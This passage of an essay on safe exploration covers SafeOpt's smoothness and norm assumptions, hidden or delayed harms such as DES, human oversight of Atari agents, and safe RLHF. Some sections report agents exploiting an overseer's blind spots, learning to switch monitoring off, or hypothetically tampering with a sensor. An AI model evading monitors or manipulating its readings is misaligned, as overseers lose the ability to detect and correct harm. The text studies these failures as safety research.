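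They wanted a threshold slightly worse than the score of the starting controller, with a gap of 5%. A threshold exactly equal to the starting score would have left no margin, and SafeOpt could not have certified anything nearby. (Taken literally, their printed formula puts the threshold 5% better than the starting score, which would make the starting controller itself unsafe. Their explanation makes sense only if they meant worse.)

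The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of the two gains, some of which were certain to cause a crash. In 30 flights it never tried a combination below the threshold, and it found a fast, smooth controller, whereas the starting one had performed poorly. It first ran three trials close to the starting gains, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best region. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with a combination that makes the drone unstable.

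All four requirements hold here. The hazard was known, it had a score and a threshold, the cameras recorded every flight, and a mediocre flight was a warning sign well before a crash. But the cameras measured performance, which is only a proxy for stability. A slowly growing wobble might barely affect performance over five seconds but crash the drone after a minute. The researchers also used confidence bounds of two standard deviations, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover these flights.

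### Hazards that nobody has listed

Suppose that a learner could be in either of two worlds. One is harmless, and every setting there is safe. In the other, the seed is safe but every other setting does some damage that the learner never observes. The argument that no learner can deal with this has two premises:

- The same actions produce the same observations in both worlds, with the same probabilities.
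- The learner chooses each action using only its past observations, whatever its designers built in beforehand, and perhaps some random numbers.

The learner has no observations before the first trial, so it chooses its first action in the same way in both worlds. As long as it stays at the seed, it sees the same things in both worlds and keeps choosing in the same way. So the probability that it ever leaves the seed is the same in both, and in the harmful world this is also the probability that it does harm. A learner that keeps this probability below 5% must therefore have a more than 95% chance of never leaving the seed in the harmless world, where it could have explored freely.

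The argument does not depend on how the learner reasons, so a more intelligent learner does no better. More data does not help either. Building in knowledge beforehand that rules out the harmful world can help. SafeOpt's user claims to have this knowledge by supplying a safety function, since the guarantee protects people only if that function covers every harm that matters.

The first premise is the easiest to attack, because few harms are perfectly hidden. People who get hurt complain, see a doctor or stop using the product, and a learner that could observe this might tell the two worlds apart. I think this is a good reason to let a learner observe more than its own sensor readings. But the signs may come only after a lot of damage, and somebody still has to recognise them as signs of harm.

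The argument applies equally to people, who try new things every day without any such guarantee. It does not show that exploring is unwise, and someone who thinks the harmful world is very unlikely may reasonably explore. But uneventful trials cannot make that person any more confident, because the trials would be just as uneventful in either world.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, has a formal version of this problem. In a monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, a separate monitor determines which rewards the agent sees. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart. If we count hidden harm as a negative reward that the monitor never shows, and leaving the seed brings some benefit, the two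 worlds form an unsolvable problem, because the best policy leaves the seed in one world and stays there in the other. In the extreme case, which researchers call hopeless, any policy could be optimal. This happens, for example, when the agent never sees any rewards.

The agent may still have a sensible goal even when some rewards may never be observable. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses minimax-optimality for such cases, which in general means choosing the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. If the hidden harm is serious enough, the minimax choice in the two worlds is to stay at the seed, which is safe but means the agent never learns anything.

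### Harm that comes too late

Diethylstilbestrol is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. Studies in the 1950s showed that it did not prevent either, and its use declined. *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma*, a review of a rare cancer, estimates that about 5% of pregnant women in the United States took the drug in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

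The same review describes seven women, aged 15 to 22, whom a Boston hospital treated for clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix between 1966 and 1969. Their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them. Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer reported the connection in a 1971 paper, and *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, a summary of that paper, describes it as the first to make the link. The National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens, Fourteenth Edition* notes that this cancer typically develops in elderly women, but that the daughters of women who took DES developed it between the ages of 10 and 30. The unusual age probably helped doctors notice a pattern in so few cases.

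An algorithm like SafeOpt would not have detected this. If the safety function had been the health of the mother and the newborn child, no reading would have shown the drug's effect on the daughters. Even if someone in 1940 had suspected a risk of cancer in the children and made that the safety function, the first useful readings would have come 15 to 20 years after each trial. To use them, researchers would also have needed records of which mothers had taken the drug and how much.

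After the TGN1412 trial, the expert group recommended waiting for one volunteer's reaction before treating the next. In that trial, the wait would have been hours. For DES, the same precaution would have meant about one round of trials per generation. Even then the results would have been incomplete. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) were still measuring how the cancer risk changed as the exposed generation grew older.

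When harm appears late, the usual remedy is to measure an early sign that predicts it, such as a change in cells that precedes a tumour. This shortens the wait, but the learner is then measuring a proxy, and somebody must already know that the proxy predicts the harm.

### When the reading improves but safety does not

SafeOpt's proof requires the reading to be close to the true safety value at every setting the algorithm might try. A proxy can be accurate at the settings people normally use and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose that at one of 1,000 settings, the proxy gives an excellent reading although the true value is far below the threshold. A random pick has a one in a thousand chance of hitting that setting, but a program that looks for the best reading will choose it once its search gets that far. A program that is better at searching will get there sooner, even if it has no intention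 to deceive.

The agent may also be able to affect the instrument. A program that controls a whole reactor could lower the temperature reading by cooling only the area around the thermometer. The quadrotor's optimizer could not do this because it only chose two gains. An agent in an open environment has far more actions available, and some of them may change its sensor readings.

A less dramatic possibility is that the agent learns to go unobserved. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a small environment in which the agent can switch monitoring on and off. The agent receives rewards either way, but it sees them only when monitoring is on, and it is penalized for that. It has to turn monitoring on at first to learn where the reward is. After that, its best policy is to leave monitoring off. This is harmless in that environment, but if the monitor were a safety sensor, the agent would stop taking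 readings as soon as the penalty outweighed their value to it, and SafeOpt needs a reading at every trial. Designers can avoid this problem by making the readings compulsory and keeping the switch out of the agent's reach.

### Human judgement in place of a sensor

People can often recognise danger without being able to write a formula for it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could take the place of the safety sensor while an agent learned to play Atari video games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any action that would lead to a "catastrophe" with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

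Losing a video game harms nobody, so "Trial without Error" defines a catastrophe for each game. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not die on the first level. The overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment, and so needed no skill at the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by the human and then the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not eliminate them.

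In Road Runner, agents can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat an easy part of the first level. An earlier version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could go to the top right corner of the screen and let the Coyote kill it there. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger in that position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had in effect been searching at random for the Blocker's mistakes, and it earned points for finding one. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled training examples, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

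Saunders and colleagues also compared this with an agent that received large penalties for catastrophes but was free to cause them. That agent never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason seems to have been forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3.

The main obstacle was labour. The researchers estimated the overseer's time as

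time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed to train the Blocker.

In Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame and the agent tried a catastrophic action about once every 166 frames, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. The agent tried such actions that often only because it was a beginner. After it had learned to avoid them, it tried one in about 100,000 frames, and at that rate collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching. For a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate was at least a year. A person watching an agent also has to be quick enough to step in, and has to see the danger coming, which nobody could have done with DES.

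The agents in those experiments were primitive by current standards. In more recent work, people judge a language model's answers instead of watching an agent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model on these judgements, and some versions maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harmfulness. Those versions can exceed the limit during training even if the final model stays within it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that should stay within the limit throughout training, including in the slightly altered models it tries out to learn which way to adjust.

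The method asks many evaluators whether a response is acceptable and converts the share who say yes into a graded margin. With the most common formula, a share p gives a margin of log(p/(1 − p)), so 50% gives zero and 60% gives about 0.4. The method averages the margin over many responses and subtracts an allowance for error. It then takes a step that improves helpfulness, with an added term that protects the margin more strongly as it shrinks. It limits the step so that no margin can lose more than half its value.

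Under the paper's assumptions, this keeps every model the method runs within the limits with high probability. Several of these assumptions resemble SafeOpt's. The starting model must be known to be safe with some margin to spare, and the model's behaviour must change smoothly with its parameters. The formula connecting the evaluators' answers to the true margin must also be known and correct. Whenever any margins are small, some change to the model must be able to increase all of them at once. "Safe" describes the model's average behaviour, so a safe model may still give some harmful responses.

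Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, adjusting only 8 parameters. Across three runs, the estimated safety margin stayed positive and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A rival method reached 2.94 but exceeded the safety limit in 43.5% of its steps.

The researchers used scores from other models to simulate 256 evaluators per question, with no human participants, and generated the answers with the formula that the method assumes. By my count, one run of 300 steps needed roughly 157 million simulated judgements. At ten seconds each, those would take one person about fifty years of nonstop work. Real evaluators may also share blind spots. If they all miss the same kind of harm, the margin will look adequate and adding evaluators will not help.

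### Whether a constraint is just part of the objective

These methods all keep the limit on harm separate from the goal. OpenAI's work on *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for research on safe exploration, illustrates why with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose careful driving earns 50 an hour, and reckless driving earns 100 but causes one collision an hour. If the fine is 30, reckless driving still earns more, at 70 an hour after the fine. With a separate constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it, which here would take a fine of more than 50.

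On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah and Aray (Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym) debated what research of this kind achieves. Hubinger generally regarded such constraints as part of the objective, specified in a slightly different way. On this view, constrained training is mostly part of the problem of specifying what people want, and writing a constraint does not help a designer who cannot say what is unsafe. He accepted that a constraint also helps with safe exploration if it limits the experiments that training adds on purpose, such as occasional random actions.

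Shah pointed out that existing research defines safe exploration as avoiding accidental mistakes, and that in practice an engineer decides what a mistake is. He agreed that this makes little sense for powerful AI systems, but thought it made a lot of sense for current ones because the engineer's knowledge can guide the training. For instance, a self-driving car should never collide during training. He also gave the Atari experiments as an example. Ray doubted there would be a sharp line. A robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but designers would also like it to avoid movements that wear out its joints, and he expected most cases to fall in between.

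I think Hubinger is right about identifying a hazard and giving it a number. None of the algorithms helps with that, and a threshold is only as good as the judgement used to set it. But SafeOpt also restricts which experiments the learner may run while it searches, which an objective alone does not do. In Chen and colleagues' language model test, both methods had the same goal and the same limit on harm, but only one stayed within the limit throughout. The model used to score the responses determined what counted as harmful before either method started.

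## Inferring safety from nearby trials

SafeOpt treats a good reading at one setting as evidence that similar settings are safe. Without this inference, it could only repeat the safe seed. The inference holds if the safety function is smooth enough, but "smooth enough" combines three separate claims, all of which SafeOpt needs.

### Three claims about smoothness

The weakest claim is that the safety function is smooth, meaning that it has no jumps and that its steepness has some limit, which may be unknown. This is often reasonable to believe, but a straight line is smooth whatever its slope, so smoothness alone is not enough to certify any new setting. In the earlier worked example, the seed was at least 0.4 above the threshold, and a slope limit of 2 certified every setting within 0.2 of it. A slope limit of 1,000 would certify only settings within 0.0004.

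So the user must also know an upper bound on the roughness before the first trial. SafeOpt uses two such bounds, the Lipschitz constant L and a bound on the RKHS norm.

The distance between settings must also match the hazard, so that settings close together are about equally dangerous. The difference in milligrams may work for comparing doses of one drug, but the distance between names in an alphabetical list will not work for comparing different drugs. Mathematically, this requirement is part of the claim about L, because L limits the change per unit of a particular distance, and a bad distance makes any valid L enormous. In practice, people often choose a convenient distance first and only then ask what L might be.

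### How the RKHS norm sets the width of the bounds

A kernel provides a bump centred on any setting c, with the height k(x, c) at x. Many functions are sums of such bumps, each multiplied by some coefficient α:

f(x) = α₁k(x, c₁) + α₂k(x, c₂) + …

The squared RKHS norm of such a function is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ).

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Some functions need infinitely many bumps, and SafeOpt's theorem does not apply to those that have no finite norm.

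The norm grows when a function changes a lot over a short distance. For the bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 0.2 from the earlier example, the smallest norm of a function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another is √(2/(1 − k)), where k is the kernel value between the two settings.

| Distance between the two settings | Smallest possible norm |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 |
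| 0.04 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 40 |

A user who limits the norm to 10 is therefore assuming that the function never drops from 1 to −1 over a distance shorter than about 0.04. A discontinuous function has no finite norm under this kernel.

The norm sets the width of the confidence bounds because it limits how much the function can vary between readings. If the readings are free of noise, the model's standard deviation σ(x) equals the highest value at x that a function with norm 1 can reach while being zero at every setting tried so far. Such a function could be part of f without changing any reading. If f has norm 10, this undetected part could be almost ten times as large, so the interval must extend about 10σ(x) each way. In the earlier example, a reading of 0.5 at x = 0.2 gave a prediction of 0.44 at x = 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.47. A function with norm 10 could fit that reading and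 still be as low as −4.3 at x = 0.3.

Noise adds a second term. Fiedler and colleagues replace the very cautious formula of 2015 with a tighter one, in which the interval extends this many standard deviations each way:

‖f‖ + (R/s) √(2 ln(det(I + K/s²)/δ))

R limits the size of the noise, det is the determinant, and K, I and s² are the same as in the Gaussian process formulas. The user replaces ‖f‖ with an upper limit on its value.

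Suppose the norm is 10, R is 0.01, s is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. After one reading, the formula gives a width of 10.4 standard deviations, 10 of which come from the norm. The model's standard deviation at the tried setting is still about 0.1, so the lower bound there is about 1.04 below the prediction. One reading is therefore not enough to certify any other setting unless the seed is well above the threshold. A fixed width of two standard deviations would put the lower bound only 0.2 below the prediction, which is why the shortcut is appealing.

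### What happens when the width is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on 100 random functions of one variable, all with a norm of exactly 10. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value and ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function. The valid formula guaranteed that at most 1% of runs would include an unsafe trial.

With the fixed width of two standard deviations, SafeOpt made an unsafe trial in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the function where it did worst. With the valid formula and the true norm, it made no unsafe trials. With the valid formula and a wrongly assumed norm of 2.5, it made an unsafe trial in 1,338 runs on the worst function, although the formula's guarantee was at most 100.

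| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe trial (average) | Runs with an unsafe trial (worst function) | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed width of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
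| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The last column shows how far the final choice got from the threshold towards the best possible value.

On average over all 100 functions, the assumed norm of 2.5 led to unsafe trials in fewer than 1% of runs. But the theorem's guarantee applies to each function separately, so a low average does not show that it held. A user has only one function and does not know whether it is one of the difficult ones. In a related check, the researchers fitted the model to random data and counted how often the fixed-width interval failed to contain the whole function. It failed in 2,727 of 10,000 data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 3,882, so it failed very often for some functions and rarely for others.

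Guessing a high norm is not a solution either, because it keeps many runs from starting. Even with the true norm, 30.4% of runs never started, and with twice the true norm, more than two thirds never did. It is also hard for users to know which guesses are cautious, since they cannot say whether a norm of 20 is high or low for their own system.

The length scale of a kernel determines how far apart two settings can be and still count as near. In another experiment, the researchers gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, and it made unsafe trials again. If the length scale is wrong, the true function may not have a finite norm under the chosen kernel, and then no limit on the norm would be correct.

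These tests all used artificial functions, so they do not show how often real applications go wrong. The researchers acknowledge that users of the fixed width have reported successes on real hardware. But SafeOpt is for problems where it is too risky to find out by trial and error whether the width is large enough.

### Why safe trials underestimate roughness

Estimating the roughness from data is circular, because each trial used for the estimate must be safe, and the estimate is required to determine which trials are safe. Fiedler and colleagues make this point about both L and the norm, and note that a hard safety requirement rules out any tuning phase before the guarantee begins.

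Estimates of L from safe settings also tend to be too low, because the steepest slope between any two tried settings is at most L and may be far below it. In the earlier worked example, the function dips below the threshold of zero between 0.85 and 0.95. The first two readings were 0.5 at x = 0.2 and 0.7 at x = 0.4, which gives a slope of 1, while the correct limit was 2. An algorithm that took 1 as the limit would have certified every setting up to 1.0 from the second reading, including the whole dip.

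The norm has the same problem. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, found that as readings accumulate, the norm of the fitted model approaches the true norm from below. They also pointed out that a function may be roughest in the unsafe regions that a safe algorithm avoids, for example because a controller becomes unstable there.

A limit on the norm would have to come from knowledge outside the trials, but no such knowledge seems to be available. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot at present derive a limit from what they usually know. For common kernels, mathematicians can describe the norm as a kind of energy that is higher for functions that wiggle rapidly. This helps intuition but does not give a number for a particular machine.

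Engineers can sometimes work out a limit on L from physics. Suppose an engineer is choosing the power of a heater that warms 10 litres of water for ten minutes. Each extra kilowatt adds 600 kilojoules, which can raise the temperature by at most about 14.3 °C, and heat losses only lower this figure. So the engineer knows before running any trials that L is at most about 14.3 °C per kilowatt. The limit would be wrong if something in the tank released heat, but the engineer can check for that.

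### Certifying with a slope limit alone

The earlier worked example used the certification rule from LoSBO, an algorithm by Fiedler and colleagues. LoSBO relies only on a slope limit L and a noise limit E for safety. If both limits are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee leaves a failure probability δ. A poor kernel or a confidence interval that is too narrow can make LoSBO's search less efficient but not unsafe.

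In the tests above, LoSBO made no unsafe trials, almost always got started and found better settings than any version of SafeOpt. However, the researchers calculated L from the test function and added 10%, which no real user could do. They also gave SafeOpt the true norm. The comparison shows how the algorithms perform with correct information, but gives little evidence about whether users can get it.

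The noise limit E also needs care, because many measurement errors follow a bell curve, which has no maximum. If E is three standard deviations of such noise, a single reading is too high by more than E about once in 740 times. In a run of 20 trials, the chance of at least one such reading is about 2.7%, and a certificate based on it could be wrong. A safe setting just above the threshold can also produce a reading below it, and an operator who sees this may trigger an expensive emergency stop. The researchers therefore set E to twice the real noise limit. They have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it does not on some unusual functions.

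Other researchers have done the opposite, keeping the norm and discarding the Lipschitz constant, L. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) call L a difficult tuning parameter. Their method certifies a setting as safe from that setting's own lower confidence bound and picks the trial that should reveal most about whether some other setting is safe. The user still has to choose the kernel, and the guarantee still needs a bound on the norm.

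Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is usually unknown too and about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reply in effect that L can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and that practitioners have to judge each case. Both sides are right about some systems. A physical law limits the slope for the heater, but no such law covers the quadrotor's flight score, so its designers would have had to rely on a simulator.

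### What newer methods assume instead

Tokmak and colleagues try to estimate a high enough limit on the function's norm. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings so far, up to noise, and calculates the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms and uses the next largest as its limit. With the paper's settings, it can discard nearly 80 of the 1,000. A neural network trained on other artificial functions sets a minimum for the limit. The limit tends to tighten as readings accumulate, because the random functions have to agree with more of them. The algorithm also calculates separate limits for small regions around the readings, where the function may be smoother than it is overall.

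In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the limit was too low for two of them. In a one-dimensional search on a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting when it assumed 25. The new algorithm avoided both problems. It also tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, which balances upright on a rotating arm, in 30 trials, all of them safe.

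The method assumes that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same source as the norms of the artificial functions. Researchers cannot check this because they never see how nature produces functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they have in effect placed a prior on the unknown function. They argue that assuming a tight limit on the norm from the start also imposes prior knowledge, and that their method can at least adjust its limit as data arrive.

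*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025), by some of the same researchers, deals with noise. Many guarantees require noise without heavy tails, and many assume that its size is the same at every setting. Radar readings and network delays do not always meet these conditions. The new method simulates the noise many times in each round and uses the largest simulated error as the limit on the noise. For a single function, it needs 71 simulated errors in the first round at the levels used in the paper. It still assumes that the user knows the RKHS norm and can simulate the noise correctly.

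In one example with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, the new method stayed safe while a standard algorithm did not. But the researchers had given the standard algorithm a noise limit of 0.00001, although typical errors at a setting of 0.5 were around 0.1. The example therefore mainly shows the danger of a noise limit that is too low.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* uses neither the norm nor L. The user supplies a model that can generate complete random functions. In each round, the algorithm generates many functions that fit the readings and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as its bounds. In an example with 1,000 settings, a standard rule for choosing how many functions to generate required 21,338. A refined rule required 1,877 in total and gave tighter bounds over most of the range.

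This method can handle jumps if the user's model produces functions with jumps. The guarantee assumes that the true function is another draw from the same model, and the paper leaves the effect of a wrong model to future work. The guarantee also applies to each trial separately. In the paper's experiments, each trial was guaranteed at least a 90% chance of being safe, so the theorem did not rule out an unsafe trial among the 20 on a real pendulum, although none occurred.

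| Method | What the user no longer needs | What the user must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| LoSBO | A limit on the norm | A slope limit and a noise limit |
| Norm over-estimation | A limit on the norm or the slope | A kernel, and random functions that resemble the true one |
| Bounds for general noise | Noise of one standard type | A kernel, the norm, and a correct simulation of the noise |
| Function-based bounds | A limit on the norm or the slope | A model that generates functions like the true one, including any jumps |

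Every method in the table also needs a safe seed.

### Adding up the risk

Let p be the chance that at least one of a guarantee's assumptions is false. If they are all true, an unsafe trial has a probability of at most δ. If any is false, the theorem promises nothing, and in the worst case an unsafe trial is certain. Therefore

total risk ≤ δ + p.

Suppose that p, the chance of a wrong assumption, is 2%. With δ = 0.01, the total risk is at most 3%. Reducing δ to one in a million would lower this limit only to 2.0001%. Halving p while keeping δ at 0.01 would lower it to 2%.

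Reducing δ also widens the interval suspiciously little. In the example with a norm of 10, going from one in a hundred to one in a million adds at most 0.22 standard deviations to a width of more than 10. Nearly all the width comes from the assumed norm, so the safety of the trials depends almost entirely on the user being right about the norm.

The guarantee of Tokmak and colleagues includes a version of this sum. They accept a 10% chance that the estimated norm is too low and set δ to 0.01, so all trials are safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. This figure excludes a 1% allowance for an unlucky draw of random functions and the unknown chance that the true function does not resemble them.

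Adding the chance of a false assumption to δ gives a worst-case risk, because a false assumption does not always lead to harm. When SafeOpt assumed a norm of 2.5, it made an unsafe trial in 13.38% of runs on the worst function. If a false assumption never led to harm more often than that, a 2% chance of one would add less than 0.3% to the total risk, and reducing δ from 0.01 would be worthwhile. But the 13.38% comes from tests on 100 artificial functions, and no theorem bounds the rate for a real system.

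Model error also differs from noise in that it can affect every system running the same algorithm. If 1,000 identical robots each run with δ = 0.01, noise should cause at most about ten runs to fail on average. But if the slope limit they share is wrong, it is wrong for all 1,000.

### Hazards that begin abruptly

Flutter is a vibration of an aircraft's wing or tail that draws energy from the airflow. Below a critical speed, vibrations die away after a disturbance, but above it they grow and can break the structure within seconds. Test pilots therefore raise the speed in steps, and engineers measure the vibration at each step before they approve the next one. SafeOpt explores in a similar way, and the low starting speed corresponds to its safe seed.

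If the engineers measured only the size of the vibration in steady flight, they would see almost nothing until flutter began. Tokmak and colleagues illustrate this with a deviation that is multiplied by a number a at every time step. It shrinks if a = 0.9999 and grows if a = 1.0001. After 1,000 steps, a deviation of 1 becomes 0.90 in the first case and 1.11 in the second. After 100,000 steps, it becomes 0.00005 or about 22,000. A safety function based on the final deviation is therefore extremely rough, because a tiny change in a can change its value enormously.

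The number a passes smoothly through 1, so an engineer who can measure how quickly the vibration dies away (the damping) has a safety function that may decline gradually, even though the hazard arrives suddenly. Choosing a better quantity to measure can therefore give gradual warning of a sudden hazard, which is why flight-test engineers measure damping.

Damping can also fall steeply. Suppose it is 3% at 500 knots, 3% at 520 and 2.5% at 540, then drops to −1% at 550. The steepest slope in the first three readings is 0.025 percentage points per knot. An engineer who took this as the limit would certify every speed up to 640 knots, although flutter starts at about 547. The true slope is 0.35 points per knot, 14 times steeper, and it shows up only in readings taken close to or beyond the speed at which flutter starts. Engineers reduce this problem by calculating the flutter speed beforehand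 and testing models in wind tunnels, which gives them information from outside the flights.

A method that allows for jumps does not remove the difficulty. If the user's model gives every step a 1% chance of a sudden drop below the threshold, no valid bound can certify the next step as 99.9% safe. The user can accept a 1% risk at each step, stop exploring, or find evidence that a sudden drop is less likely.

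Distance is harder to judge for computer commands, because commands that look almost the same can have very different effects. On Unix systems, "crontab -e" opens a user's list of scheduled jobs for editing, while "crontab -r" deletes the list, usually without asking for confirmation. The commands differ by one character, and E and R are next to each other on many keyboards.

Suppose the distance between two commands is the number of characters in which they differ, safe commands have the value 1, unsafe commands have the value 0, and the safety threshold is 0.5. As with the earlier yes-or-no signal, an L large enough to allow for the drop from the safe command to the deleting one stops SafeOpt from certifying any new command. An L of 0.5 would let SafeOpt explore, but SafeOpt would also certify the deleting command.

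This distance can also be large between commands that do the same thing. The commands "rm -r logs" and "find logs -delete" look quite different, but both delete the folder called logs. An algorithm that compares characters could learn that one is dangerous without learning anything about the other. A distance used to judge safety should compare what the commands do.

### Whether a learned distance would help

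Machine learning can provide such a distance. A neural network can turn each item into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the distance between two lists serves as the distance between the items. Items that look different can be close together if the network has learned that they are alike in some relevant way.

Which items a network places close together depends on its training. A network trained to predict text tends to group items that occur in similar contexts. The two crontab commands occur in the same manuals and tutorials, so such a network may well place them close together. A better approach for inferring safety would be to run many commands in sealed copies of a system, record their effects, and train the network to place commands close together only when their effects are similar.

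If the distance between two settings is defined as the difference between their safety values, L equals 1 and every certificate is correct. But calculating that distance requires already knowing the safety function. Training a network to approximate it requires some examples that show the hazard, and those must come from sealed copies, past accidents or unprotected trials.

A convincing test of a learned distance would need several things:

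1. People measure the safety value of many items without using the network.
2. They divide the difference in safety value by the learned distance for every pair of items. The largest result is the smallest L that could be correct.
3. They repeat this with items that the network did not see in training, including kinds of items that it has never seen.
4. Somebody deliberately searches for pairs that are close together but differ greatly in safety.

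If the network gives a safe item and an unsafe item the same representation, no value of L will work for that distance.

The deliberate search matters because random pairs are weak evidence. If 3,000 random pairs all stay within the limit, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one pair in 1,000 breaks it. An algorithm that relies on 10,000 such pairs could still rely on about ten bad ones, and a single bad pair can lead it to certify an unsafe setting. An algorithm that keeps testing the edge of its safe set is also more likely than a random sample to reach places where the safety value falls quickly.

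A learned distance may also change during a run, but SafeOpt's proof uses a fixed one. If the network keeps learning from the trials, two settings that were far apart may become close, and the old L may no longer be valid. The user would have to keep the network fixed during the run, or repeat the tests and recalculate the certificates after every update.

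## How the number of trials grows with the number of things varied

Almost every success so far involved only a few adjustable quantities. The quadrotor had two gains, and Chen and colleagues adjusted eight of a language model's roughly three billion parameters. Even when the slope limit is correct, each extra quantity multiplies the number of trials needed to explore all the options.

### Counting the trials

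Suppose every variable runs from 0 to 1, and each safe trial certifies all settings within 0.1 of it in every variable. With one variable, a trial covers an interval of length 0.2, so five trials cover the whole range. With two variables, a trial covers a square with sides of length 0.2, so covering the whole range takes 25 trials. With d variables, it takes 5^d trials.

| Variables | Trials to cover every option | Points on a grid with 50 values per variable |
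|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 125 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 15.6 billion |
| 20 | 95 trillion | about 10³⁴ |

Some antenna configurations take a day to test. At one trial a day, covering two variables takes less than four weeks and covering six takes almost 43 years.

SafeOpt would need more trials than this, because it can only try settings that earlier trials certified. On a line, a trial at 0.1 certifies settings up to 0.2, so the next trial can be no further than 0.2. Covering the line this way takes nine trials instead of five. The count also rises if "within 0.1" means straight-line distance. Each trial then covers a ball, which in 20 dimensions fills only a tiny part of the cube around it, so covering everything takes almost 4 billion trillion trials at a minimum.

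A smoother function needs fewer trials, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each trial certifies everything within 0.25 of the tested point, two variables need 4 trials and 20 variables need about a million. To avoid this growth, the user has to know something about the function's overall shape. For example, as with SGP-UCB, a linear safety function of 20 variables takes only 20 suitably different measurements. If only two of the 20 variables matter and the user knows which two, the problem has only two dimensions.

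### The cost of computing over a grid

The last column of the table concerns computing time, which is a separate problem. SafeOpt calculates a confidence interval for every option in every round, including options it will never try. At a millionth of a second per interval, a grid of 15.6 billion points takes more than four hours per round, even before the algorithm looks for expanders. Fiedler and colleagues therefore call such algorithms impractical above about three dimensions.

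LoS-GP-UCB is designed for problems with moderately many dimensions. It uses LoSBO's certification rule, so each reading certifies at most a ball of settings around the trial. After 30 trials, the safe set is therefore at most 30 balls plus the seed, and a computer can store their centres and radii without a grid. The algorithm then searches the balls for the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. Safety still depends only on the slope limit L and the noise limit E. However, the algorithm no longer looks for expanders. SAFE-UCB also did not look for them, and it sometimes got stuck inside its safe set.

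Computing time also grows with the number of past trials. In a basic implementation of a Gaussian process, doubling the number of readings makes the calculation take about eight times as long. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. In a simulation of a robot arm with two tuning parameters, SafeOpt needed about an hour on a laptop to suggest its last setting after about 400 trials. The new algorithm, CoLSafe, needed 12.3 seconds.

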